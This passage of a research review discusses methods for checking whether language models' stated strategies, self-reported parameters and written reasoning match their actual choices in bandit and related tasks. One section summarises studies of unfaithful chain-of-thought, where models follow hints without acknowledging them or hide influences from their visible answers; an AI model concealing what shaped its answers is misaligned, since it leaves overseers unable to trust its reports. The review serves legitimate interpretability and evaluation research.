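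- For the 70/30 target, the numbers ran only from 0.23 to 0.65. The rule gives A for anything below 0.7, so the model followed its rule in every call and always answered A.
- For a skewed target with five options, the answer agreed with the written number in only 20% of calls. Here the model wrote a number and then ignored it.

A bandit study can separate these faults in the same way, by applying the stated rule to the number in the model's own text.

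Training that teaches a model to follow instructions makes the problem worse. In three families of small open models, the average error rose from 0.19–0.20 before this training to 0.34–0.54 after it. In a fourth, OLMo-2, it rose at each of three training stages, from 0.24 to 0.44. Extra training on non-instruction text did not raise the error in Qwen2.5. Jang and colleagues prompted the models differently before and after instruction training, which could account for part of the difference. But the error also rose when they kept the prompt fixed and added the weight changes from that training in increasing amounts.

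GPT-4o is an old model, but Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five described the targets almost perfectly, but when sampled one answer at a time, they missed by more than 0.2 in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 did better than most, choosing the more likely option in 77% of calls for the 70/30 target. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models on requests for a single random number from a named distribution, so researchers should retest each new model instead of assuming it has the same fault.

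In Thompson sampling, the player draws a possible payoff for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. Language models may draw from too narrow a range. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models generating people's heights produced a standard deviation of about 1 to 6 cm when the target was 10 cm. If two arms differ by 10 points in estimated value and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10, Thompson sampling picks the lower arm 24% of the time. If the draws have a standard deviation of only 3, it picks that arm about 1% of the time. A language model could therefore state the rule correctly and follow every step, yet have fitted parameters close to those of a greedy player.

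### Repeating the comparison with a random-number tool

These results suggest a test for bandit studies. The researcher first collects the model's stated strategy and its choices without a random-number tool. If the strategy calls for random choice but the fitted parameters show none, the researcher reruns the same games with the tool and logs every draw. If the mismatch disappears, the stated strategy correctly described the intended rule, but the model had failed to carry it out without the tool.

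The log also makes the match rate a fairer test of a random strategy. "I explore 10% of the time" doesn't specify which rounds, so even a model that follows the rule perfectly will not match every round-by-round prediction. Once the model has written that it explores when the draw is below 0.1, a logged draw of 0.04 predicts exploration on that round. If exploring means picking any arm at random, predicting which arm requires a second logged draw.

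A remaining mismatch has several possible causes. If the model draws a number and then chooses against its own rule, it has the second fault that Jang and colleagues found. If it states a rate of 10% but follows a threshold of 0.02, the stated rate was wrong. If it rarely or never requests a draw, the test has not yet separated execution from intention. This happened in the matching game, where Gemma used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at higher values of k, and its average error did not improve. The next step would be to instruct the model to draw a number every round.

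Offering a random-number tool can change the model's strategy as well as its execution, because the offer suggests to the model that random numbers are useful. Foster notes that the tool condition also adds a paragraph describing the tool and a chance to continue after receiving a number. A control could offer a tool that returns something irrelevant, such as the current round number. The precision of the estimated exploration rate also depends on the number of games. If the true rate is 10%, 20 games of 100 rounds give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

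Where a tool is impractical, the model can generate its own randomness. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and compute the choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division. For a 30/70 target, this cut DeepSeek-R1's error on a standard measure of divergence from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the level of an ordinary random-number generator. GPT-4o's error fell from 0.117 to 0.010. A single self-written number had failed in the experiments of Jang and colleagues. A long string probably works better because it combines small variations across many characters. Supplying a fresh random string from outside also helped, further evidence that the models could follow a random rule once they had a source of randomness. Models below about 8 billion parameters sometimes failed at the arithmetic.

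None of these experiments with prescribed probabilities or matching games involved learning from rewards. A bandit player has to estimate the payoffs, decide how much to explore and revise both as results come in, so the tool may help less there than it did for Foster. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an encouraging case, an agent built by Arumugam and Griffiths. It uses three language models, one of them specifically to draw a hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs. The agent kept the efficient exploration of the Thompson-style algorithm it was modelled on, including in the word game Wordle. However, exploration can be efficient even if the draws don't match the beliefs exactly, so a bandit study would still have to check the draws themselves.

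## Asking for numbers: self-reported weights and parameters

Researchers can check the number in a stated strategy, such as "I explore 10% of the time," against the model's choices. They can also ask the model for numbers directly, such as how much one bad result lowers its estimate of an arm's value, and compare the answers with fitted parameters. The best-controlled test of such answers so far is *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). Its models chose between products instead of playing a bandit game, so they did not have to learn from rewards during the task, but most of the design also applies to bandit games.

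### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 agents, each of whom repeatedly makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The agent has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and picks the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent. The training examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.

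To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices on behalf of each agent, each in a separate conversation. They then used logistic regression to estimate the weight the model gave each attribute, much as a bandit fit estimates α or ρ. These estimates correlated with the agents' true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

To collect the self-reports, the researchers showed the model two options in a new conversation and asked it to state how heavily it weighted each attribute, without giving its decision. They averaged ten reports per agent. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights estimated from the choices.

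| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| From the original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on the agents' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| On 100 new agents, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| On 100 new agents, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the agents, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Plunkett and colleagues say the best correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

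The last two rows come from a third experiment, on weights that nobody had instilled. The new agents did not appear in the fine-tuning on choices, so a model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean had to rely on its existing associations with him. Training on reports about the original agents still made reports about the new ones more accurate. This result is the closest to what a bandit researcher needs, because nobody instils an ordinary model's learning rate either. But the experiment is less well controlled. The choices a model makes without that training probably follow common sense, and a different model with the same common sense might guess the weights about as well.

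### What the controls exclude

The weights in the first experiment were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. Most buyers like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ones. The fine-tuned models might have kept some of their old preferences and reported those, so the researchers asked the original models the same questions. The near-zero correlations in the first row show that old preferences explain very little of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

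Using separate conversations prevents a model from inferring its preferences from its own past choices. The model also cannot recite the weights, because they never appeared in the examples of choices. The researchers later trained the models on correct reports and tested them on different agents, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised report.

Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may still have taught a model to choose like Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's tastes, with no link between the two. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility, and although they call their question an introspection prompt, they take no position on whether the models introspected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. Stored knowledge would still be useful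 for comparison with fitted parameters, but it could go out of date. A model that has stored "I explore a lot" may repeat it under a prompt that makes it stop exploring.

### Do the report and the choice share a cause?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, reaching correlations of about 0.9 with the intended weights, but their reports were far less accurate. The 4B and 8B models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their own choices, which the researchers cannot fully explain. Only the 32B model showed signs of learning to report accurately.

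Even at that size, accurate reports came late. In a 32B run with better training settings, an early checkpoint's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can choose correctly for a long stretch of training while describing its choices badly. When the researchers let the checkpoints reason before answering, the accuracy of the reports did not drop early in training, but they tried this on only one run.

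To look for a common cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters (small sets of added weights) on the early and late copies. Each adapter learned the preferences of one new character. This gave 32 pairs of models in which both members chose well but only one reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices, did the same for the reports, and compared the two profiles. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

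They also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured its performance on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices draw on the same stored preferences, but only at the group level. The scores overlap too much to support the same conclusion about any single model.

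Models that nobody has fine-tuned in this way may lack such a link. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added fixed patterns to a model's internal activity while it answered questionnaires or played two risk-taking games, one about how many cards to flip and the other about how far to pump up a balloon. Patterns derived from descriptions of risk-taking people, or of broader personality types, clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not clearly shift play in any test. Patterns derived from the models' own choices shifted play in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. If exploration in a bandit works similarly, a prompt could change how a model describes its exploration without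 changing how much it explores.

### Comparing the report with an outside reader's

Researchers test whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider cannot learn by comparing its predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about it. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 by having models predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character of a reply, and fine-tuned another model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

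The advantage was limited to simple cases. Models predicted the length of their own replies no more accurately than if they had always guessed the most common answer. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?"

A model could also make these predictions by silently working out its answer and reading off the second character, without knowing why it answers as it does. Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether models know the reasons. According to Plunkett and colleagues, that study used example behaviours to make models risk-seeking or risk-averse, and the models then reported the new tendency with no hint of it in the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues adopted this method and asked models for numbers.

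Later findings on whether a model has special access to facts about itself are mixed:

- *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an objection to the result of Binder and colleagues. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and nothing resembles a model more than itself. For this reason, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares each model with another that has nearly identical knowledge. Similarity largely accounted for the advantage.
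- In *Would this change your answer?*, two models each learned to predict their own behaviour and the other's from the same data. The outsider did as well as the model itself.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the opposite for explanations. A model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger.
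- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found an advantage in efficiency. Teaching a model to describe its own internal features took less data than teaching another model to describe them.

One of these disputes concerns the model's sampling temperature, a number that resembles a bandit parameter. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a lightweight form of introspection.

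*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with four GPT and Gemini models and varied the kind of sentence they had to write. Models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Other models that saw the same sentences judged the temperature as well as the writer did, and neither did better than chance. A model asked how much it explores in a bandit task could make the same mistake by counting switches in its log as exploration when an unlucky run of rewards caused them.

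The same control is easy to add to a bandit study. The researcher gives the log of arms and rewards to a different model, presents it as another player's game, and asks the questions that the player itself received. What the comparison shows depends on what the player could see:

- If the player answered at the end of the game, it had the log too. A self-report that predicts new choices no better than the outside reader's answer adds nothing to the log. If the player's earlier reasoning was still in its prompt, the outside reader needs that reasoning as well.
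- If the player answered in a fresh conversation, the outside reader has more evidence than the player had. A self-report that nevertheless comes closer to the fitted parameters would be hard to explain without self-knowledge. Another outside reader, shown only the rules of the game, reveals how far general knowledge goes.

Since similar models predict each other well, one of the readers should be the player's own model in a new conversation. If it does as well as the player when the log is presented as someone else's, having played the game gave the player no advantage. A self-report that fails to beat the outside readers can still be true, but the researcher could have obtained the same description without asking the player.

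### Numbers from models that nobody trained to report

No published study appears to have asked a language model for its learning rate, level of exploration or perseveration and compared the answer with a fit. The closest is *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studies medical decisions. Models read a case and either diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate prompt, they stated how probable the illness was. A softmax choice model used these answers to estimate the penalties that each language model's decisions implied for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Only the ratios between the penalties can be interpreted, because multiplying all the penalties and the noise by the same number leaves the choices unchanged.

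The researchers then asked each model for its cost ratios. Every model gave a missed illness more weight, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied. The table shows the share of decisions that the stated and implied ratios each reproduced.

| Model | Ratios the model stated | Ratios fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
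| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The fitted ratios have an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. Scoring the stated and fitted ratios on new cases would be fairer, but the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is still too large to dismiss. Asking about one specific case instead of the whole domain helped two models slightly and made DeepSeek-R1 worse. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less often and the fitted ratios changed substantially, so whether a stated ratio matches the fit could depend on the prompt.

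In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options with four attributes and asked them only to name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. The named attribute had the largest fitted contribution 61% of the time, and some mismatches were probably close calls between two attributes. Reasoning raised agreement for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B in all three subject areas. Agreement fell for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model.

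### A version for learning rates

A bandit study could follow the design of Plunkett and colleagues closely, with simulated learners in place of condo buyers.

1. Create about 100 named learners that follow the reference model, each with its own game and its own random values of α, φ and ρ. The values should be independent of each other. If fast learners also explored more, a model that knew one parameter could guess the other.
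2. Fine-tune a language model on the learners' choices. Each example shows a history and the arm that the learner chose next, with no words about strategy. Some games need payoffs that change, because a learner that rarely switches reveals little about its α.
3. Have the fine-tuned model play new games as each learner, and fit the parameters to its choices. The reports should be compared with these fitted values, since the model may have learned something other than the intended ones.
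4. Ask about the parameters in a fresh conversation.

The fourth step needs more care than it did with condos. A condo prompt contains only two options, but a bandit prompt normally includes a history of choices, and a history of the learner's own choices would reveal its habits. The question should therefore include either no history or one in which a program picked the arms at random.

Asking the question in a separate conversation from the game also prevents the answer from influencing how the model plays. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) compared stated intentions with behaviour in 11 models. In a card-flipping game, the two correlated at 0.22 when they came from the same conversation. Across the study's four tasks, agreement collapsed for most models when they came from separate conversations.

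A model asked for its "learning rate" may recite a textbook value such as 0.1 or describe the setting used to train neural networks. Questions in plain language avoid this problem. For each parameter, the table pairs a general question with a worked case whose answer can be converted into a number.

| Parameter | General question | Worked case | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | "How much does one bad result change your view of a machine, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely)?" | "You expect 50 points from a machine and it pays 0. What do you expect from it now?" | 40 points gives α = 0.2 |
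| φ | "How strongly do you favour machines you know little about?" | "You have just played machine C. Machine A has averaged 50 over ten plays, and you have played B twice. What average would make B equally attractive?" | With U = 1/√N, 46 points gives φ ≈ 10 points |
| ρ | "How strongly do you tend to repeat your last choice, whatever it paid?" | "Two machines look equally good and equally familiar, and you have just played the first. In how many of 100 such cases would you play it again?" | 73 gives ρ = ln(73/27) ≈ 1 |

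Worked cases and general questions test different things. A model can answer a worked case by simulating its choice internally, as in the self-predictions that Binder and colleagues studied. A correct answer then shows that the model can predict its next move, but not that it can describe its habits. General questions require that description, but their scales are looser, so the answers are better suited to comparing learners than to exact conversion into parameter values.

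The same controls also apply here. One is to ask the original model the same questions, which shows how it would answer without the training. Another is to score each learner's reports against a different learner's parameters, which shows how much agreement a typical answer would get. A third is to have an outside reader estimate the parameters from a sample of the learner's choices.

If the reports fail, the first things to check are the size of the model and the length of training, because accurate reports appeared late in the experiments by Atkinson and colleagues. If they succeed, the researcher can train the model on accurate reports for some learners and then ask how it plays as itself. The model's ordinary play yields only one fitted α per condition, so testing its reports about itself requires many conditions, such as different payoffs, numbers of arms and levels of reasoning effort.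 Accurate reports could then again come from common sense, because any model might guess that more reasoning brings more exploration. The researcher can test for this by checking whether outside readers guess equally well from the descriptions of the conditions alone.

### High correlations and biased reports

The correlations above measure whether higher reports go with higher fitted values. They ignore any constant error. Suppose four learners have fitted learning rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and two models report on them:

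| | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Correlation | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | |
| Reports by model A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Reports by model B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undefined | 0.1 |

Model A's reports rank the learners perfectly but are all far too high. Their average error is four times that of Model B's reports, which don't distinguish between the learners.

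Model A's error would lead to wrong predictions. If learner 2 values one arm at 0.5 and another at 0.35, and the first arm gives no reward, the fitted α of 0.2 lowers the first arm's value to 0.40, still higher than the other arm's. The reported α of 0.6 lowers it to 0.20, so the learner should prefer the other arm.

Scaling errors matter less for preference weights, because doubling all the weights leaves the preferred option the same. The values of α and ρ have fixed meanings, so a bandit study should report the average signed error alongside the correlation. If the error is constant, the researcher can estimate it from half of the learners and correct the other half's reports.

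A low correlation can also mislead, because the fitted parameter may hardly vary or the fit may be unable to estimate it precisely. Wang and colleagues measured how reliably their fits distinguished one run of a model from another. The learning rate was highly reliable. With equal arms, the reliability of the inverse temperature (β) was about zero because nearly every estimate was at the upper limit allowed in the fit, so even a perfectly accurate report of β could not have correlated with those estimates.

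## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the choice

Even a perfect match rate does not show that a model's reasoning drives its choices, because the model may pick an arm from the history and then write a reason that suits it. To find out, a researcher has to change the reasoning and keep the history fixed. There are three main ways to do this:

- Cut the reasoning off partway and make the model choose at once. If it picks the same arm as it did after the full text, the missing part did not change the choice. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this test on exam questions. *LIFT* (2025) notes an advantage of cutting, which is that it adds no unnatural step that could itself disturb the model.
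- Replace the reasoning with text the model wrote for a different decision, and check which decision's choice the model now makes.
- Change one stated fact or conclusion, and check whether the choice changes as that statement implies.

All three require a model that will continue from reasoning someone else has altered, which in practice means an open-weight model. The experiments below used a grid world, a file system and exam questions rather than bandits.

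### A grid world where choices settle halfway

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. Each turn, it was given the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

Their analysis is closely related to parameter fitting. They inferred from the moves how much the model valued each state, using the reference model's exponential choice rule but replacing an arm's estimated value with the value of the state a move leads to. They fixed the inverse temperature β at 1 and fitted the state values. The fit was rough. In states not used for fitting, it predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning and 29.2% of those made without it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

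They also trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to estimate what it appears to believe about its position, the key and the door. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best single move under that belief minus the expected value of the move the model makes. In a constructed example, moving right is worth 2.47 on average across the positions the model considers possible, and the best move, up, is worth 3.95, so moving right has a gap of 1.48.

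Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These values come from separate fits, so their scales may differ. But the gap's share of the total expected loss, which does not depend on scale, also fell, from 69% to 46%. The belief that the probes decoded became less precise after the model reasoned, so a clearer picture of the grid does not explain the improvement. In three selected decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in bandit tasks.

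To see when the choice forms, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning of 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a move at each cut. The probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through, typically with more than 500 tokens left. In 753 decisions, they could identify a sentence in which the model committed to its move. The preferred move had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

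The definition of a textual commitment accounts for some of that lead. A sentence counts as a commitment only if no later sentence mentions a different move. If the model settled on "up" early and later remarked that "down" was blocked, its textual commitment would still come after that remark.

The transplant test combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Given 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed that reasoning. It assigned only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the prompt.

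The effect at the 10% cut is surprisingly strong, given that after the first 10% of its own reasoning the model gives its eventual move a probability of only about 0.35. A general preference for one direction may contribute, since in decisions that ended with a move to the right, that move had a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. A bandit transplant should therefore draw its reasoning equally often from decisions for each arm.

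For the third test, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence instead of editing one. The new sentence said that, after another look at the grid, the model's second-favourite move was the correct one. The table covers the 201 cuts where this was not the move the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Cuts at which the inserted move became the favourite |
|---|---|
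| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's favourite move at only 9.6% of cuts, so the effect comes from the claim rather than the interruption. However, the model had to move immediately afterwards, so it could not check the claim.

### How a settled choice can still depend on the text

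The early settling is compatible with the strong effect of inserted text because the two findings concern different parts of the reasoning. When the preferred move settles halfway through, the model has already written half of its text, and that half may have settled the move. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and it settled before the text had considered any particular move in only 37% of decisions. The choice usually appears in the text long after the model could have acted on it, but this does not show that the model usually chooses first and reasons afterwards.

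The insertion test shows what would happen if the rest of the text were different. Normally the second half agrees with the settled preference, so removing it changes nothing. For example, if a bandit player has written that arm A averages 0.70 and arm B 0.40, cutting three further sentences in favour of A would leave the choice at A. But if the next sentence stated instead that the two averages were the wrong way round, the player might well choose B. The later text is normally redundant, but the model still processes it. The effect of confidence fits this account, since a stronger preference is harder to overturn.

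The inserted sentence named a move but gave no reason for it. The test therefore shows that text can control the choice, but not that the facts and rules in the model's own reasoning do.

### Swapping the whole reasoning and editing one fact

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) came closer to testing the facts. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Background jobs switched locks on or off and reported only which file had changed. The models had to work out from the history which files were locked, much as a bandit player works out averages from a reward log.

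On 400 saved histories per model, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file when it did not reason, compared with 6% when it did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 40% to 4%. Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots left the rates at 47% and 40%. Giving the models an accurate table of every lock lowered the rates only to 32% and 16%, so the reasoning did more than supply correct facts.

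For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. They gave the model the history with the locked file, together with the reasoning it had written for the other history. The table shows the number of pairs in which the model moved the locked file.

| Model and history | With its own reasoning | With reasoning written for the unlocked file |
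|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, lock never changed | 0 of 114 | 43 of 114 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lock never changed | 0 of 104 | 41 of 104 |
| Qwen3-8B, lock switched once | 4 of 122 | 39 of 122 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lock switched once | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |

In the first two rows, the swapped reasoning almost completely overrode the history. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed the decision about whether to move the file in at most two pairs. The last row is an exception, probably because there was little to transfer. Even when the file was unlocked, Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning led it to move the file in only 12 of 303 pairs.

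Editing a single fact, by contrast, rarely changed the choice. Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, such as changing "locked" to "unlocked". This changed whether the model moved the file in just one of 337 edited texts. One edited text listed a file as unlocked but still concluded that the model should not touch it, and the model left it alone. Counting choices alone would have missed another effect. For Qwen3-8B, the edit raised the log-probability of moving the locked file by 4.2, which makes the move about 67 times as likely, but the starting probability was so low that the move never became the most likely command.

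Work on question answering also suggests that the conclusion of the written reasoning is important. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, found that two Qwen3 models lost at most two points of accuracy when they kept only the last line of their reasoning. In the main experiment, the researchers changed a fact in the source passages after the model had reasoned. When models continued directly from the old reasoning to an answer, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of cases.

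Three models followed the current evidence 30 to 61 percentage points more often when a separate request gave them the same reasoning followed by the new passages. For two of them, most of this difference came from the order of the reasoning and the passages. Deleting the reasoning reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both formats, so a deletion test can show that a model benefits from its reasoning without showing whether it follows the reasoning or the evidence when they disagree. The order effect is another reason to keep a bandit's reward log in the same position as in the games that produced the fitted parameters.

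### What research on unfaithful reasoning adds

Written reasoning can drive a choice and still misstate the reasons for it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites 2023 results from Turpin and colleagues as suggesting that chains of thought often misstate why a model gave its answer. Following their approach, Anthropic gave models a hint about the answer and checked whether their reasoning mentioned using it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

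More recent open-weight models often mention the hint, but mainly in their reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 such models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the visible answer acknowledged it. Someone reading only the visible answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. The gap was especially large for gpt-oss-120b. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that this model acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. A bandit study that codes only the explanation beside the chosen arm could similarly miss the influence of the arms' order or names, which can affect choices without appearing in a stated strategy.

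Written reasoning can influence a choice even when it omits what shaped that reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that had led a model to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted increasingly long portions of it under the same question with the hint removed, and the model gave the hinted answer increasingly often. The hint had worked partly through the text, by biasing many small steps. Perseveration could work the same way in a bandit task. A model inclined to repeat its last choice might write a flattering summary of that arm and then follow the summary, without mentioning the inclination.

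How much the reasoning matters also depends on the task. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short. They found that reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from partial reasoning: probing the model's internal activity, forcing the model to answer at that point, and having a second language model read only the text.

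On general-knowledge questions, probes and forced answers often revealed the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could find it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast between the two kinds of questions was weaker for gpt-oss-120b.

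Even on the easier questions, some of the text reflected real uncertainty. Responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout had less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks per step as other responses. But these remarks did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" in a transcript does not reliably show when the model switched answers.

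Bandit rounds with one clearly leading arm are probably similar to the general-knowledge questions, and rounds that involve a close race or a full UCB calculation to the harder ones. Researchers should report the results of cutting reasoning short separately for clear and close rounds. If the results are pooled, many easy rounds could hide the few in which the reasoning decides the choice.

### Changing one average in a bandit

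None of these experiments edited a bandit player's reasoning, but the test is simple to design. Suppose arm A has given a reward on 11 of 20 plays and arm B on 4 of 10. The model starts its reasoning by writing that arm A averages 0.55 and arm B averages 0.40. The researcher stops it there, changes 0.40 to 0.70, leaves the reward log unchanged, and lets the model finish reasoning and choose. Comparing 100 continuations from the edited text with 100 from the original shows how much the edit changes the choice. Stopping before the model has compared the arms avoids the problem in the file-system experiment, where the old conclusion remained after the edit.

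The fitted β predicts how large the shift should be if the model uses the stated average as the arm's value. Raising B's value by 0.30 raises the log-odds of choosing B over A (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by 0.30 × β, or 1.5 at β = 5. With no other terms, this raises the probability of B from 32% to 68%. If A was the last choice and the perseveration parameter ρ is 1, the probability rises from 15% to 44%. The comparison should use log-odds because the increase in log-odds is the same in both cases, while the increase in probability is smaller in the second.

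The prediction's accuracy depends on the fit. Because the text uses plain averages, the fitted model should also update its values by plain averaging rather than with a fixed learning rate. An estimate of β at its upper limit can't be used because the predicted shift would probably be too small.

Editing the average to several values is more informative than a single edit. The table gives the predicted probability of choosing B at β = 5 for three ways of using the edited number. The last column is for a player that always picks the arm with the higher average in its text.

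| Average stated for B | Ignores the edit | Gives it half weight | Gives it full weight | Always picks the higher stated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (original) | 32% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 32% | 38% | 44% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 32% | 44% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 32% | 50% | 68% | 100% |

A model could follow the last column in this test and still have a fitted β of 5 in ordinary games if it sometimes miscalculated the averages and then always acted on what it wrote.

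If the edit does not shift the choice, the model may have chosen from the reward log without using the edited number, or it may have corrected the error before choosing. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that nine open-weight models mostly still reached the right answer when they continued from reasoning with wrong steps, false facts or irrelevant text inserted, and that larger models recovered more reliably. The researcher should read the continuations and, if they restore the 0.40, force a choice immediately after the edited sentence. If the choice still does not shift, the stated average probably has little influence on it.

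A partial shift, such as a rise from 32% to 50%, can arise in two ways. The model may give the edited number half weight every time. Or it may correct the number in half of the continuations, choosing B in 32% of those, and accept it in the other half, choosing B in 68% of those. Calculating the shift separately for continuations with and without a correction distinguishes the two.

A full shift to 68% means the stated average affects the choice about as strongly as the fitted model predicts. This is better evidence for the fit than accurate prediction of ordinary choices, because the fitting data included no edited texts. It doesn't show that comparing averages is the language model's whole strategy. The language model might also accept any confident claim, as gpt-oss-20b did in the grid world.

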